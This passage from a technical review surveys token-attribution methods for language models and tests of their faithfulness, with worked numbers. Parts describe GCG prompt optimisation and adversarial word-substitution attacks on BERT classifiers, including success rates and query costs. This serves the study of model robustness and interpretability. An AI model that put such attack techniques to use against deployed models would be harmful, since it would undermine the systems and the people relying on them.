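Most of these searches produce text that looks like gibberish. For a picture of a goblin covered in branches, GCG's prompt included "greener", "ears" and "trees", along with "cohen" and "goog". It also included "criticalrole", the name of a web series about Dungeons & Dragons. Williams and colleagues suggest that this single token carries many associations with fantasy creatures. The search doesn't reward grammar, so it tends to leave out connecting words.

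Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied such prompts in 18 models. For each ordinary prompt $\mathbf{p}^*$, they used GCG to find a different prompt $\mathbf{p}$ that leads to the same continuations. They sampled $n$ continuations $\mathbf{d}_i$ from the original and measured how much less likely the new prompt made them:

$$d(\mathbf{p}^* \| \mathbf{p}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ \log P(\mathbf{d}_i \mid \mathbf{p}^*) - \log P(\mathbf{d}_i \mid \mathbf{p}) \big]$$

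They then removed each token in turn and measured how much this changed the prompt's effect. One token usually mattered far more than the others, and it was often punctuation at the end. One original prompt was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its optimised version was a string of words such as "Bee", "Bananas" and "dancers". Removing the final full stop from that string gave a score of 16.23, while the next most important token, "Bee", scored 2.75. Removing the full stop from the original prompt also gave a high score, 14.80.

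The optimised prompts used more tokens that were rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models have learned less about these tokens, which may give the tokens a stronger signal during the search. If so, optimised prompts and glitch tokens partly share a cause, but the experiment didn't test this.

Studies disagree about how much of an optimised prompt is filler. Melamed and colleagues found that most tokens had little influence, in line with *Evil twins are not that evil*. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) unexpectedly found the opposite. Replacing a token with an "unknown" marker usually changed the output more in an optimised prompt than in a natural one. The findings are partly compatible, because one token can dominate a prompt while the rest still matter more than the average word in an ordinary sentence. The tests also differ, because replacing a token leaves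 a strange marker in the prompt and deleting it doesn't.

Prompts that read oddly can still show what a direction represents. Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them an author, rate how clearly GCG's prompts did this. The ratings correlated with activation at 0.645, and prompts that activated a direction more than any ordinary text did were mostly easy to interpret. Penalizing unlikely text made the search less effective and didn't make the prompts significantly clearer. When ADAPT was used to activate two directions at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets, its prompt included "Stark magnet", a reference to the film character Tony Stark.

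Melamed and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a few of each model's internal activations and found that they could distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy. But the models may not depend on those activations to respond to optimised prompts. In most layers, setting the activations to zero changed the models' predictions for natural prompts about as much as for optimised ones.

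## Other ways to score tokens, and what each costs

Input reduction and gradient-guided edits both start from a ranking of tokens that takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. Other attribution methods avoid some of the errors in that ranking, usually by running the model more often. Most also require choosing a setting, such as a baseline, noise level or number of samples.

### Methods that use gradients

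The gradient norm scores a token by the size of its slopes alone, $\|\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} f\|$. Unlike the dot product, it can't cancel to zero for a token with steep slopes, but it also can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Madsen and colleagues argue that multiplying the gradient by the input embedding may make the explanation less faithful, because the input isn't part of the model. Their own formula takes the norm of the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token present equals gradient times input, so this norm mixes that estimate with the slopes for thousands of absent tokens.

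SmoothGrad is for gradients that change sharply between almost identical inputs. It adds random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_j$ to the input $m$ times and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} f(y \mid \mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_j)$$

The noise level can change which token ranks highest. In the two-word model $z = 2\tanh(3a) + 0.5\,b$, with $a = b = 1$, the slope for $a$ is 0.06 because tanh is saturated. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average slope to 0.07. A standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to 0.62, above the 0.50 for $b$, because some noisy copies land on the steep part of tanh.

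Integrated gradients reaches the steep part systematically. It moves from a baseline $\mathbf{r}$, such as an input of zero vectors or padding tokens, to the real input in $k$ equal steps, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (\mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{r}_i) \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{s=1}^{k} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} f\Big(\mathbf{r} + \frac{s}{k}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{r})\Big)$$

In the two-word model with a baseline of zero, the average becomes an integral as the steps get smaller:

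$$\int_0^1 6\,(1 - \tanh^2 3t)\,dt = 2\tanh 3 \approx 1.99, \qquad \int_0^1 0.5\,dt = 0.50$$

Gradient times input gave scores of 0.06 and 0.50. The new scores add up to 2.49, which equals the rise in $z$ from the baseline to the input. This property, called completeness, holds for any differentiable model if the steps are small enough.

It also provides a way to choose $k$, because $k$ is too small if the scores add up to much less or more than the change in output. With one step, the formula reduces to gradient times input, and $a$ scores 0.06. Its score rises to 1.39 with five steps, 1.84 with 20 and 1.98 with 200. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end gives 1.99 with five steps.

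The choice of baseline is harder to check, because completeness holds for every baseline. If both words start from 0.5 instead of 0, $a$ scores 0.18 and $b$ scores 0.25, which reverses their order, because tanh is already fairly flat at 0.5. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three baselines on photographs. Its test takes the model's confidence as pixels are added, highest-scored first, and subtracts the model's confidence as pixels are removed in the same order. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

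Integrated gradients scores also depend on the path chosen. The straight line increases all the inputs together, but other paths satisfy completeness too. In the redundant model $z = 2\tanh(3(a + b))$, the straight line gives each word a score of 1.00, while moving $a$ from 0 to 1 before moving $b$ gives $a$ 1.99 and $b$ 0.01. Kim and colleagues designed a path for images that introduces large structures before fine detail, because they attribute much of the noise in the scores to fine detail. In a small trial on text, their method came close to ordinary integrated gradients only with a setting that made the two paths similar.

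Relevance propagation replaces the slope with a rule for dividing up the output. It starts with the output score and works back through the layers. At each layer, it divides the relevance $R_j$ of a unit among that unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{h_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} h_{i'} w_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight in unit $j$. A function such as tanh passes back its full share regardless of its slope, so saturation doesn't shrink the score. The scores for the two-word model are again 1.99 and 0.50.

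The method needs a suitable rule for every kind of layer. Attention and LayerNorm need their own rules because they aren't weighted sums with fixed weights. Ali and colleagues provided such rules by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants. In the basic rule, the denominator is close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, which makes the shares very large, so practical versions add a small constant to it. In a network made only of weighted sums and ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input on the raw score, so it doesn't fix that method's problems.

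### Methods that only run the model

Occlusion replaces one token or image patch, runs the model again and records the drop in confidence. Leave-one-out is the version that deletes the token. Occlusion measures the actual change in confidence instead of estimating it from a gradient, but the result depends on what replaces the token or patch. It also assigns almost no importance to either of two redundant words.

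The score in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids choosing a replacement by averaging over the whole vocabulary:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(\mathbf{r} \mid \mathbf{x})}{\sum_v p(v \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}) \; p(\mathbf{r} \mid \mathbf{x}_{i \to v})}$$

In this formula $\mathbf{r}$ is the response, and $\mathbf{x}_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in position $i$. Bayes' rule turns the model's next-token probabilities into $p(v \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$, the probability of finding $v$ there given the rest of the prompt, so the average gives more weight to prompts that are more probable under the model. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, computing the average for every position in a 20-token prompt would take about a million forward passes unless one leaves out unlikely tokens.

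A negative score means that other tokens would make the response more probable. In one prompt to a small Llama model, the word "Passage" introduced a text about the Cassini space probe. The word's second token, "age", had a negative score, and the model's answer was a muddle of quotation marks and grammar notes. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer that gave the correct year, 1997.

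LIME removes many words at once. It creates $N$ altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model whose weights become the scores:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(y \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j), \, \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z}_j)\big) + \lambda \|\mathbf{w}\|_1$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}_j$ has a 1 for each word that copy $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j$ keeps and a 0 for each word it lacks. The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability, and $\ell$ measures how far that probability is from the model's. LIME needs no gradient and isn't limited to tiny changes around the input, but it assumes that a weighted sum describes the model well over the sampled copies, and it requires choosing how to sample them. The original version compared texts as unordered collections of words, so its measure of similarity may not match that of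 a model that reads words in order.

The last term in the formula penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This shortens the explanation but makes input reduction awkward, because all the words with a score of zero tie for removal.

Anchors, a later method, gives a short list of words instead of scores. Madsen and colleagues describe it as a search for words that keep the prediction the same in at least a fraction $\tau$ of the altered texts containing them. Among the lists that meet this threshold, it picks the one that occurs in the most texts. A reduced input only has to keep the prediction the same for one text.

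If two words tend to appear or disappear together in LIME's samples, the fit can shift weight from one to the other without changing its predictions. Shapley values, which come from game theory, settle how to share the credit. Suppose the words arrive one at a time in random order. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output $v$ when it arrives, where $S$ is the set of words already present:

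$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Computing exact scores for 20 words requires running the model on all $2^{20}$ subsets, about a million runs, so in practice people sample random orders. In the redundant model, a word contributes 1.99 if it is added first and 0.01 if it is added second, so its average contribution is 1.00. With 50 random orders, the standard error of that average is about 0.14, so words whose true values are close can be ranked in the wrong order.

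Kernel SHAP estimates the same values with a weighted regression on subsets. A subset of $s$ words out of $M$ gets the weight

$$\frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M - s)}$$

For 20 words, the weight is 0.05 for a subset of one word and about 0.000001 for any particular subset of ten. The regression therefore relies most on subsets that are nearly empty or nearly complete. The nearly empty ones are the least like ordinary text, and Madsen and colleagues call the need for valid masked inputs a major disadvantage.

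Attention weights require no computation beyond the forward pass, but treating them as importance scores assumes that the attention a token receives determines its effect. The weights don't capture what information the token's vector carries or what later layers do with it, and researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention counts as an explanation.

The two small models show how the other scores differ. The SmoothGrad score here is the average slope, with noise of 0.5, multiplied by the input. The last column gives the score for either word of the redundant pair.

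| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Redundant word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Relevance propagation | 1.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Shapley values | 1.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the last column, 1.00 is the word's share of the pair's total effect, and 0.01 is how much the model's output would drop if only that word were removed. Someone deciding which single word to delete next needs the second figure.

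### Counting the passes

The table below shows how many passes each method needs to rank $n$ words once, and to reduce a 20-word sentence to two words when the words are ranked again after every deletion. The counts are based on 50 noisy copies for SmoothGrad, 50 steps for integrated gradients, 50 random orders for Shapley values and 1,000 samples for LIME.

| Method | Forward, one ranking | Backward, one ranking | Forward, 20 words to 2 | Backward, 20 words to 2 |
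|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| Relevance propagation | 1 | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| Occlusion by deletion | $n + 1$ | 0 | 208 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 50 | 50 | 901 | 900 |
| SmoothGrad | 50 | 50 | 919 | 900 |
| Shapley values | $50(n - 1) + 2$ | 0 | 9,487 | 0 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0 | 18,019 | 0 |

The reduction takes 18 deletions, and each shorter sentence needs a forward pass to check that the label hasn't changed. Gradient methods reuse that pass for the next ranking. Occlusion needs no separate check, because it has already run the model without the word it deletes, so its total is $1 + 20 + 19 + \dots + 3 = 208$. Running each distinct masking only once would reduce LIME's total to about 12,000, because short sentences have few possible maskings. A nine-word sentence, for example, has only 512.

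A backward pass that computes only the input gradient takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. On that basis, gradient times input needs the equivalent of 37 forward passes for the whole reduction, less than a fifth of what occlusion needs. Integrated gradients needs 1,801, almost nine times as many as occlusion. With 50 steps, it needs less computation than occlusion only for inputs longer than about 100 tokens, and with 200 steps, only for inputs longer than about 400. Gradients have a much larger advantage for photographs, which made Batched Gradient SIS practical.

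Ranking the words only once, at the start, reduces occlusion to 38 forward passes and LIME to 1,019. But without rescoring them after each deletion, the procedure may delete two words that make each other redundant.

### Memory, batching and access

Methods that use the same number of passes can differ in running time and hardware requirements. A forward pass alone can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. In a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, storing one such vector per token per layer at two bytes per number takes about 1.3 gigabytes for a 5,000-token document, and a real backward pass stores several. Storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest saves memory but adds roughly the computation of another forward pass.

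Many of the passes can run in parallel. The versions of a sentence with words deleted don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run all 20 in one batch, perhaps in little more time than a single sentence takes. The same applies to LIME's samples and the steps of integrated gradients. The 18 rounds of a reduction have to run in sequence, though, because each starts from the previous result. Once the inputs are long enough to fully occupy the processor, batching saves less time and the pass counts become a better guide to running time.

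Most language models that generate text also allow a shortcut for occlusion. Their tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so deleting the 800th token leaves the calculations for the first 799 unchanged. Reusing those results avoids about half the computation needed to test the deletion of every token in turn.

Some methods need more access to the model than a user may have. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling need only output probabilities from the model, although Madsen and colleagues note that LIME also uses a dataset. Gradient methods need a backward pass, relevance propagation needs to know every operation in the network, and attention weights exist only in models with attention. A commercial language model service may not provide even the probabilities of a fixed response. *Probabilistic Attribution* relies on running the model locally to get them.

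### Ranking words for substitution

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) measured how ranking words with less computation affects an attack. They ranked the words of a text once, by deletion, by replacement with an "unknown" token, by the norm of the loss gradient, or at random. They then went down the list, replacing each word with the synonym that most reduced the probability of the correct label, until the model's prediction changed.

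HotFlip also uses the gradient to choose the replacement, but here the gradient only sets the order in which the attack replaces words, and forward passes test the synonyms. The results below are for BERT on Yelp reviews and on the shorter SNLI sentence pairs. The synonyms came either from a word's neighbours in an embedding space or from HowNet, a database of word meanings that gave the attack many more options. "Queries" is the average number of model queries per successful attack.

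| Ranking | Yelp, embeddings: success (%) | Queries | Yelp, HowNet: success (%) | Queries | SNLI, HowNet: success (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.2 | 55 | 77.6 | 189 | 68.4 | 25 |
| Deletion | 33.7 | 189 | 91.9 | 364 | 84.8 | 47 |
| Unknown token | 33.2 | 187 | 92.3 | 344 | 85.1 | 47 |
| Random | 29.9 | 61 | 72.3 | 279 | 82.6 | 30 |

In the smaller search space, the gradient ranking matched deletion with less than a third of the queries. In the larger one, it fell 14 points behind deletion on Yelp and beat a random order by only five points. On SNLI it did much worse than random. But on short film reviews with HowNet synonyms, the gradient did better than deletion, at 56.6% against 53.6%. Yoo and colleagues report that deletion and unknown-token rankings matched or beat the gradient in 12 of 15 settings.

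They don't explain the poor results, but the norm is a plausible cause because it doesn't estimate the effect of removing or replacing a word. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about gradient times input. Deleting words gave almost the same results as replacing them with an unknown token, which suggests that the replacement function matters less for this purpose than one might expect.

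The order in which the attack changes words affects its success rate, even though it can continue to the end of the list. This is probably due to the similarity rules. Each substitution uses up some of the permitted difference from the original text, so changing unimportant words first can block a more useful change later. An important word may also have no suitable synonym. A fifth ranking accounted for this by multiplying each word's importance by the effect of its best synonym. It reached a 95.1% success rate on Yelp with HowNet, but needed 1,300 queries.

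Yoo and colleagues report the number of queries to the model and give no separate figure for backward passes. This hardly matters for Yelp, because the ranking takes one backward pass per text and counting it separately would raise the figure from 55 to 56 at most. It matters more for SNLI with embedding synonyms, where the gradient attack averaged only five queries. A larger problem is that the averages cover only successful attacks. The 189 and 364 queries for Yelp with HowNet therefore come from partly different sets of reviews, and the gradient attack's set may contain more reviews that are easy to attack.

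### Measured running times

The number of queries fell by 71% in the best Yelp case, but total time falls by less because an attack does more than query the model. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, timed the TextFooler attack on 1,000 film reviews, with BERT as the target. The attack took 17,268 seconds when it ranked words by deletion and 8,760 seconds, about half as long, when it ranked them by gradient norm. Most of the remaining time was presumably spent testing synonyms and checking that the new text was close enough to the original. Using a smaller model for the similarity check, which also needed only a tenth of the memory, cut the total to 5,988 seconds.

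Yoo and Qi wanted a faster attack so that they could train models on its output. They attacked a fifth of the training set before each pass through the data, or at least 4,000 attacks per pass for 20,000 film reviews. At the speeds above, the gradient ranking alone would save more than nine hours per pass. The faster attack still produced useful training data, since models trained on it correctly classified more than 70% of the adversarial film and Yelp reviews that had fooled ordinary models.

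For images, the running time of integrated gradients grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Kim and colleagues measured 1.05 seconds per photograph for 200 steps, or about 5 milliseconds per step, with a small network, ResNet18, on a recent data-centre processor. A method that searches for a better path used 2,040 steps on average and took about 12 seconds. Using their own path took 16% longer than ordinary integrated gradients. They ran one photograph at a time, so these figures don't show how much time batching would save.

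Backward passes take much longer in language models with billions of parameters. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni et al., 2026) avoids them by predicting the input gradient from activations partway through the forward pass, using a linear formula fitted to real gradients. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the number of single-step embedding changes from 6.1 to 71.4 per second, partly by stopping the forward pass early. Fitting the formula took 159 to 260 seconds, so the method saves time only after roughly 1,300 to 2,100 inputs, and the formula may need refitting if the model or objective changes.

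## Testing whether a token ranking is faithful

The usual test of a token ranking is to keep only the top-ranked tokens, or remove them, and measure how much the model's confidence changes. If the ranking is faithful, the top tokens should preserve the prediction on their own, and removing them should weaken it.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let $\hat{y}$ be the label that the model predicts for the full text $\mathbf{x}$, and let $R$ be the set of top-ranked tokens. If $\mathbf{x}_R$ is the text with only those tokens left and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus R}$ is the text without them, then

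$$\text{sufficiency} = f(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) - f(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{x}_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) - f(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus R})$$

Low sufficiency is good, somewhat confusingly, because it means that little confidence is lost when only the top tokens remain. High comprehensiveness is good.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a model that labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a confidence of 0.78. A ranking puts "gorgeous" and "seductive" at the top. With only those two words left, the confidence is 0.72, so the sufficiency is 0.06. If the confidence for "a witty movie" were 0.60, the comprehensiveness would be 0.18. A ranking with "a" and "movie" at the top would probably do much worse on both measures.

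Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when words are redundant. In the model $z = 2\tanh(3(a + b))$, either word alone keeps the confidence at 0.88, so a set containing just one of them has almost perfect sufficiency and almost no comprehensiveness. Reduced inputs do well on sufficiency by design. The reduced question "did" has a negative sufficiency score, −0.13, because the model's confidence rose from 0.78 on the full question to 0.91.

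Both measures became standard with ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. That year, Atanasova and colleagues compared saliency methods for text classifiers on faithfulness, consistency and agreement with human annotations. Later comparisons made the results look less settled. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2023 finding by Kamp and colleagues that conclusions depend on how many top-ranked tokens one keeps, and a 2025 finding by Zaman and Srivastava that no single measure works for every task.

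### Agreement with human highlights

One can also compare the top-ranked words with the words that people highlight as reasons for the label, but this tests whether the ranking is plausible, not whether it is faithful. When a model relies on the wrong words, a faithful ranking should look wrong to people. For example, a person would highlight "Broncos" in the question about where the Broncos practised, but the model gave the same answer without it, so a faithful ranking has to put it near the bottom.

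Basu and Chakraborty tested token rankings for three language models on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators marked the words that justify each label. The correlation between a ranking's overlap with those words and its faithfulness score was between −0.02 and 0.03. The samples were large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14 most of the time, so the tests could have missed a weaker one.

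### Text full of holes

Both faithfulness measures run the model on text with words missing, which is usually an out-of-distribution input. Hooker and colleagues retrained models in ROAR for this reason. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak when the aim is to explain one trained model. Replacing the words caused that model's confidence to fall, and training on such texts would produce a different model.

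Their own argument is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data. But the model has learned nothing from that data about texts with many tokens removed. Its output on them depends partly on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, the tendencies it has apart from that data. The importance scores therefore depend on the seed and the prior too, as do the measures meant to check those scores.

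Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's importance is the change in the model's confidence when the word is replaced with the mask token. Every score therefore depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in training. Two training runs might produce models that give this input a 0.9 and a 0.1 probability of being positive. If both models give "good" a probability of 0.95, the word's importance is 0.05 in the first model and 0.85 in the second, although both learned the same thing about it.

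The argument applies less directly to gradient times input, which ranks the tokens of a complete sentence without running the model on a damaged one. But the score still estimates how the output would change if a token's embedding were set to zero, and a zero embedding is as unlike the training data as a damaged sentence. Input reduction also computes the gradient on text with missing words from the second round onwards.

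Hase and colleagues propose making such texts familiar to the model during training. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The model learns how likely each label is given the remaining words, whereas the entropy training that Feng and colleagues used makes a model unsure of fragments. Hase and colleagues' training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six data sets, with the largest drop, from 58.8% to 57.4%, on a data set about the results of medical trials.

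The training and test inputs still don't match exactly, because training uses random fragments rather than the ones an attribution method selects. Training on the selected fragments could take up to 1,000 times as many forward passes. Training on fragments also changes the model, so it can't be used to explain a classifier that is already in use.

### What to put in place of a word

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement functions on BERT and RoBERTa models, with ten training runs of each:

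- Hide the token from the attention mechanism but leave a gap at its position.
- Replace it with the mask token.
- Delete it and close the gap.
- Set its embedding to the zero vector.
- Let a language model fill the gap with likely words, and average the predictions over several fillings.

One experiment compared ways of removing tokens from an input, including hiding them, deleting them, and replacing them with a mask token or a zero vector. Each method was applied to a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in sentence pairs from SNLI and film review sentences from SST-2. The model's accuracy on the altered inputs served as a sign of how similar they were to its training data. Since every method removed the same share of tokens, a difference in accuracy should come from the method. Accuracy was highest with hiding and the mask token. With BERT on SST-2, it was up to 10.45 points lower with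 the zero vector than with the mask token. With RoBERTa on the same data, it was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with hiding.

Gradient times input usually estimates the effect of replacing a token's embedding with a zero vector, which in these results is one of the more disruptive ways to remove a token. Using the mask token's embedding instead would estimate the effect of a milder one.

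Filling the gaps with likely words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. Part of the reason may be that Hase and colleagues used only one damaged copy of each text for this method, because filling gaps takes so long. For the other four functions, they took a majority vote over ten randomly damaged copies. The filled-in words can also point to the wrong label, which lowers accuracy without making the text look strange.

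Training on damaged text mattered much more than the choice of replacement. It raised BERT's accuracy on damaged SNLI pairs by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the differences between the replacement functions. Hase and colleagues could not include gap-filling in this part of the study because it required too much computation.

### Ranking against searching

One can search directly for a few tokens with good sufficiency or comprehensiveness instead of ranking tokens first. Hase and colleagues tested this on six text classification data sets, using 500 texts from each and ten BERT models per data set for each kind of training. They averaged the scores over four set sizes, keeping 5% to 50% of the tokens for sufficiency and removing 5% to 50% for comprehensiveness. Each method could use about 1,000 forward and backward passes in total per explanation.

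The simplest search tries random sets of tokens and keeps the best one. Parallel local search, which the paper introduces, runs ten searches at once. Each starts from a random set, typically swaps one kept token for a removed one, and accepts the new set only if the score improves. Gradient search uses gradient descent to adjust a continuous score for each token. Taylor search adapts HotFlip, using the gradient to choose which kept and removed tokens to swap, and then measures the result.

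These are some of the scores for models trained on damaged text, in percentage points of confidence:

| Method | SNLI, suff. | SNLI, comp. | BoolQ, suff. | BoolQ, comp. | Evidence Inference, suff. | Evidence Inference, comp. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 32.91 | 43.22 | 9.05 | 12.20 | −2.98 | 20.87 |
| LIME | 27.08 | 75.34 | −1.56 | 36.25 | −14.92 | 33.97 |
| Anchors | 30.96 | 48.86 | 6.07 | 15.46 | 3.04 | 13.89 |
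| Gradient search | 33.98 | 49.36 | 1.65 | 17.65 | −7.56 | 18.07 |
| Taylor search | 28.00 | 66.76 | 2.28 | 26.65 | −3.33 | 26.70 |
| Random search | 15.38 | 84.63 | −2.51 | 31.62 | −12.69 | 26.48 |
| Parallel local search | 14.16 | 86.18 | −3.52 | 47.80 | −20.33 | 38.71 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its lead over the next best method reached 5.4 points of sufficiency on Evidence Inference and 17 points of comprehensiveness on BoolQ with ordinary models. But LIME had better comprehensiveness on one data set, and on very short film sentences random search was already within 0.3 points of the best possible score.

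Integrated gradients did worse than random search in all 20 comparisons that included both. Hase and colleagues also tried a plain gradient, which did far worse still, but this result is weak evidence about gradient times input. They summed each token's gradient components without multiplying them by the embedding, and that sum doesn't estimate the effect of removing the token. The plain gradient also used a single forward and backward pass instead of 1,000.

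The comparison favours the searches in two ways. They optimise the same score that the test reports, while integrated gradients and LIME rank tokens without using it. The budget also applied separately to each set size, so a search had 4,000 passes for the four sizes, while integrated gradients and LIME each needed only one ranking for all four. When Hase and colleagues repeated the test with only 250 passes per size, LIME won 8 of 24 comparisons and the searches won 15. Random search at this lower budget still beat integrated gradients at the full budget in all 20 comparisons.

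Training on damaged text made good scores harder to reach. On SNLI, the best fragments that random search found had an average sufficiency of −1.54 with ordinary models, meaning that the models were slightly more confident on the fragments than on the full texts. With models trained on damaged text, the average was 15.38. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of random search fell by 24 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that the test is too easy with ordinary models, because many readily found fragments push their confidence towards 0 or 1. Input reduction exploits the same behaviour. Feng and colleagues found that including random fragments in training did not lengthen their reduced inputs, but the two results needn't conflict, since a model can predict the same label for a fragment with less confidence.

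Some researchers object to searching for explanations at all. De Cao and colleagues, whose argument Hase and colleagues discuss, describe a model that decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A search can remove everything except a single 8 without changing the answer, even though the model counts all the digits. Hase and colleagues reply that the problem is the search objective, and that finding the tokens a model uses requires defining "uses" and searching for that. This seems right, but it implies that good sufficiency doesn't show which tokens the model relied on in the full text.

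### What this means for deletion by gradient

Taylor search is the closest test here of gradient-guided edits. It lost to random search in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Its estimates start from a text that is already mostly hidden, and each swap turns one token fully on and another fully off, which is a large change for a linear approximation. But it beat integrated gradients in all 20 comparisons, so measuring the effect of each proposed change seems to help.

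For input reduction, this suggests that gradient times input will often miss smaller sets of words that would keep the prediction. The length of its reduced inputs is therefore only an upper bound on the number of words the model needs. The gradient may still be a good choice when computation is scarce. Reducing a 20-word sentence to two words takes the equivalent of 37 forward passes, and Hase and colleagues did not test any search with so few. With several hundred passes available, a local search is probably better.

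### Random rankings as a baseline

A comprehensiveness score of 0.5 looks impressive until one finds that removing random words gives the same score. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each set of top-ranked tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. They first scale the confidence so that 1 means the full prediction signal and 0 means no better than an empty input, written $\emptyset$:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{f(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{x}_R) - f(\hat{y} \mid \emptyset)}{f(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) - f(\hat{y} \mid \emptyset)}$$

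The win rate is the share of random sets with lower retention. In the film example, the confidence for an empty input is 0.50, so "gorgeous" and "seductive" retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79% of the signal. If 46 of the 50 random pairs retain less, the win rate is 92%. An uninformative ranking should average about 50%.

They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on film sentences, long film reviews, e-SNLI and news topics, keeping the top 20% of tokens and deleting the rest. Each cell gives the win rate for attention and then for the gradient:

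| Model | Film sentences | Film reviews | e-SNLI | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |

Across all seven models, 14 of the 28 gradient rankings and 4 of the 28 attention rankings had win rates below 50%. In the worst cases, the gradient ranked function words highest. On four film sentences with Llama 3.1, including the one with "gorgeous", it selected words such as "a" and lost to every random set. However, half of these 18 win rates were above 45%, and the paper reports margins of error of up to 5.5 points, so some of these rankings may be no worse than chance.

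The gradient beat attention in only three of 28 cases under deletion, but one of them, Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI, had the highest win rate in the study. The gradient also did well on long reviews with several models. In a separate test on BERT, it was the best of four methods on long reviews. It beat random sets by a statistically significant margin on 57.4% of them, while LIME and integrated gradients never did. Basu and Chakraborty did not invent any of these rankings, so their evidence is more independent than most. But they call their score only "gradient", so the results may not apply to gradient times input.

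The method of removing words can reverse a result. Replacing the unwanted tokens with random tokens from other texts, instead of deleting them, lowered the win rate for attention in Llama 3.2 from 86.4% to 42.6% on e-SNLI but raised it from 71.3% to 91.8% on long reviews. The random tokens excluded words that indicate a label. The typical gap between deletion and replacement was much smaller, with a median of 1.7 points on short texts, and the two results for Qwen on e-SNLI were almost identical. Masking gave very low win rates in GPT-2, 12.9% for attention and 22.0% for the gradient, so the advice to mask words in BERT doesn't extend to models that never saw mask tokens in training.

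Some of the figures may be unreliable. GPT-2's gradient rankings had a win rate of 14.7% with one wording of the e-SNLI prompt and 68.6% with another. The model's accuracy on that task was between 31% and 34%, no better than guessing among three labels, so there may have been little reasoning for any ranking to capture. For attention in GPT-2 on French film reviews, the paper reports 15.8% in one table and 49.0% in another, even though the share of tokens kept is the same.

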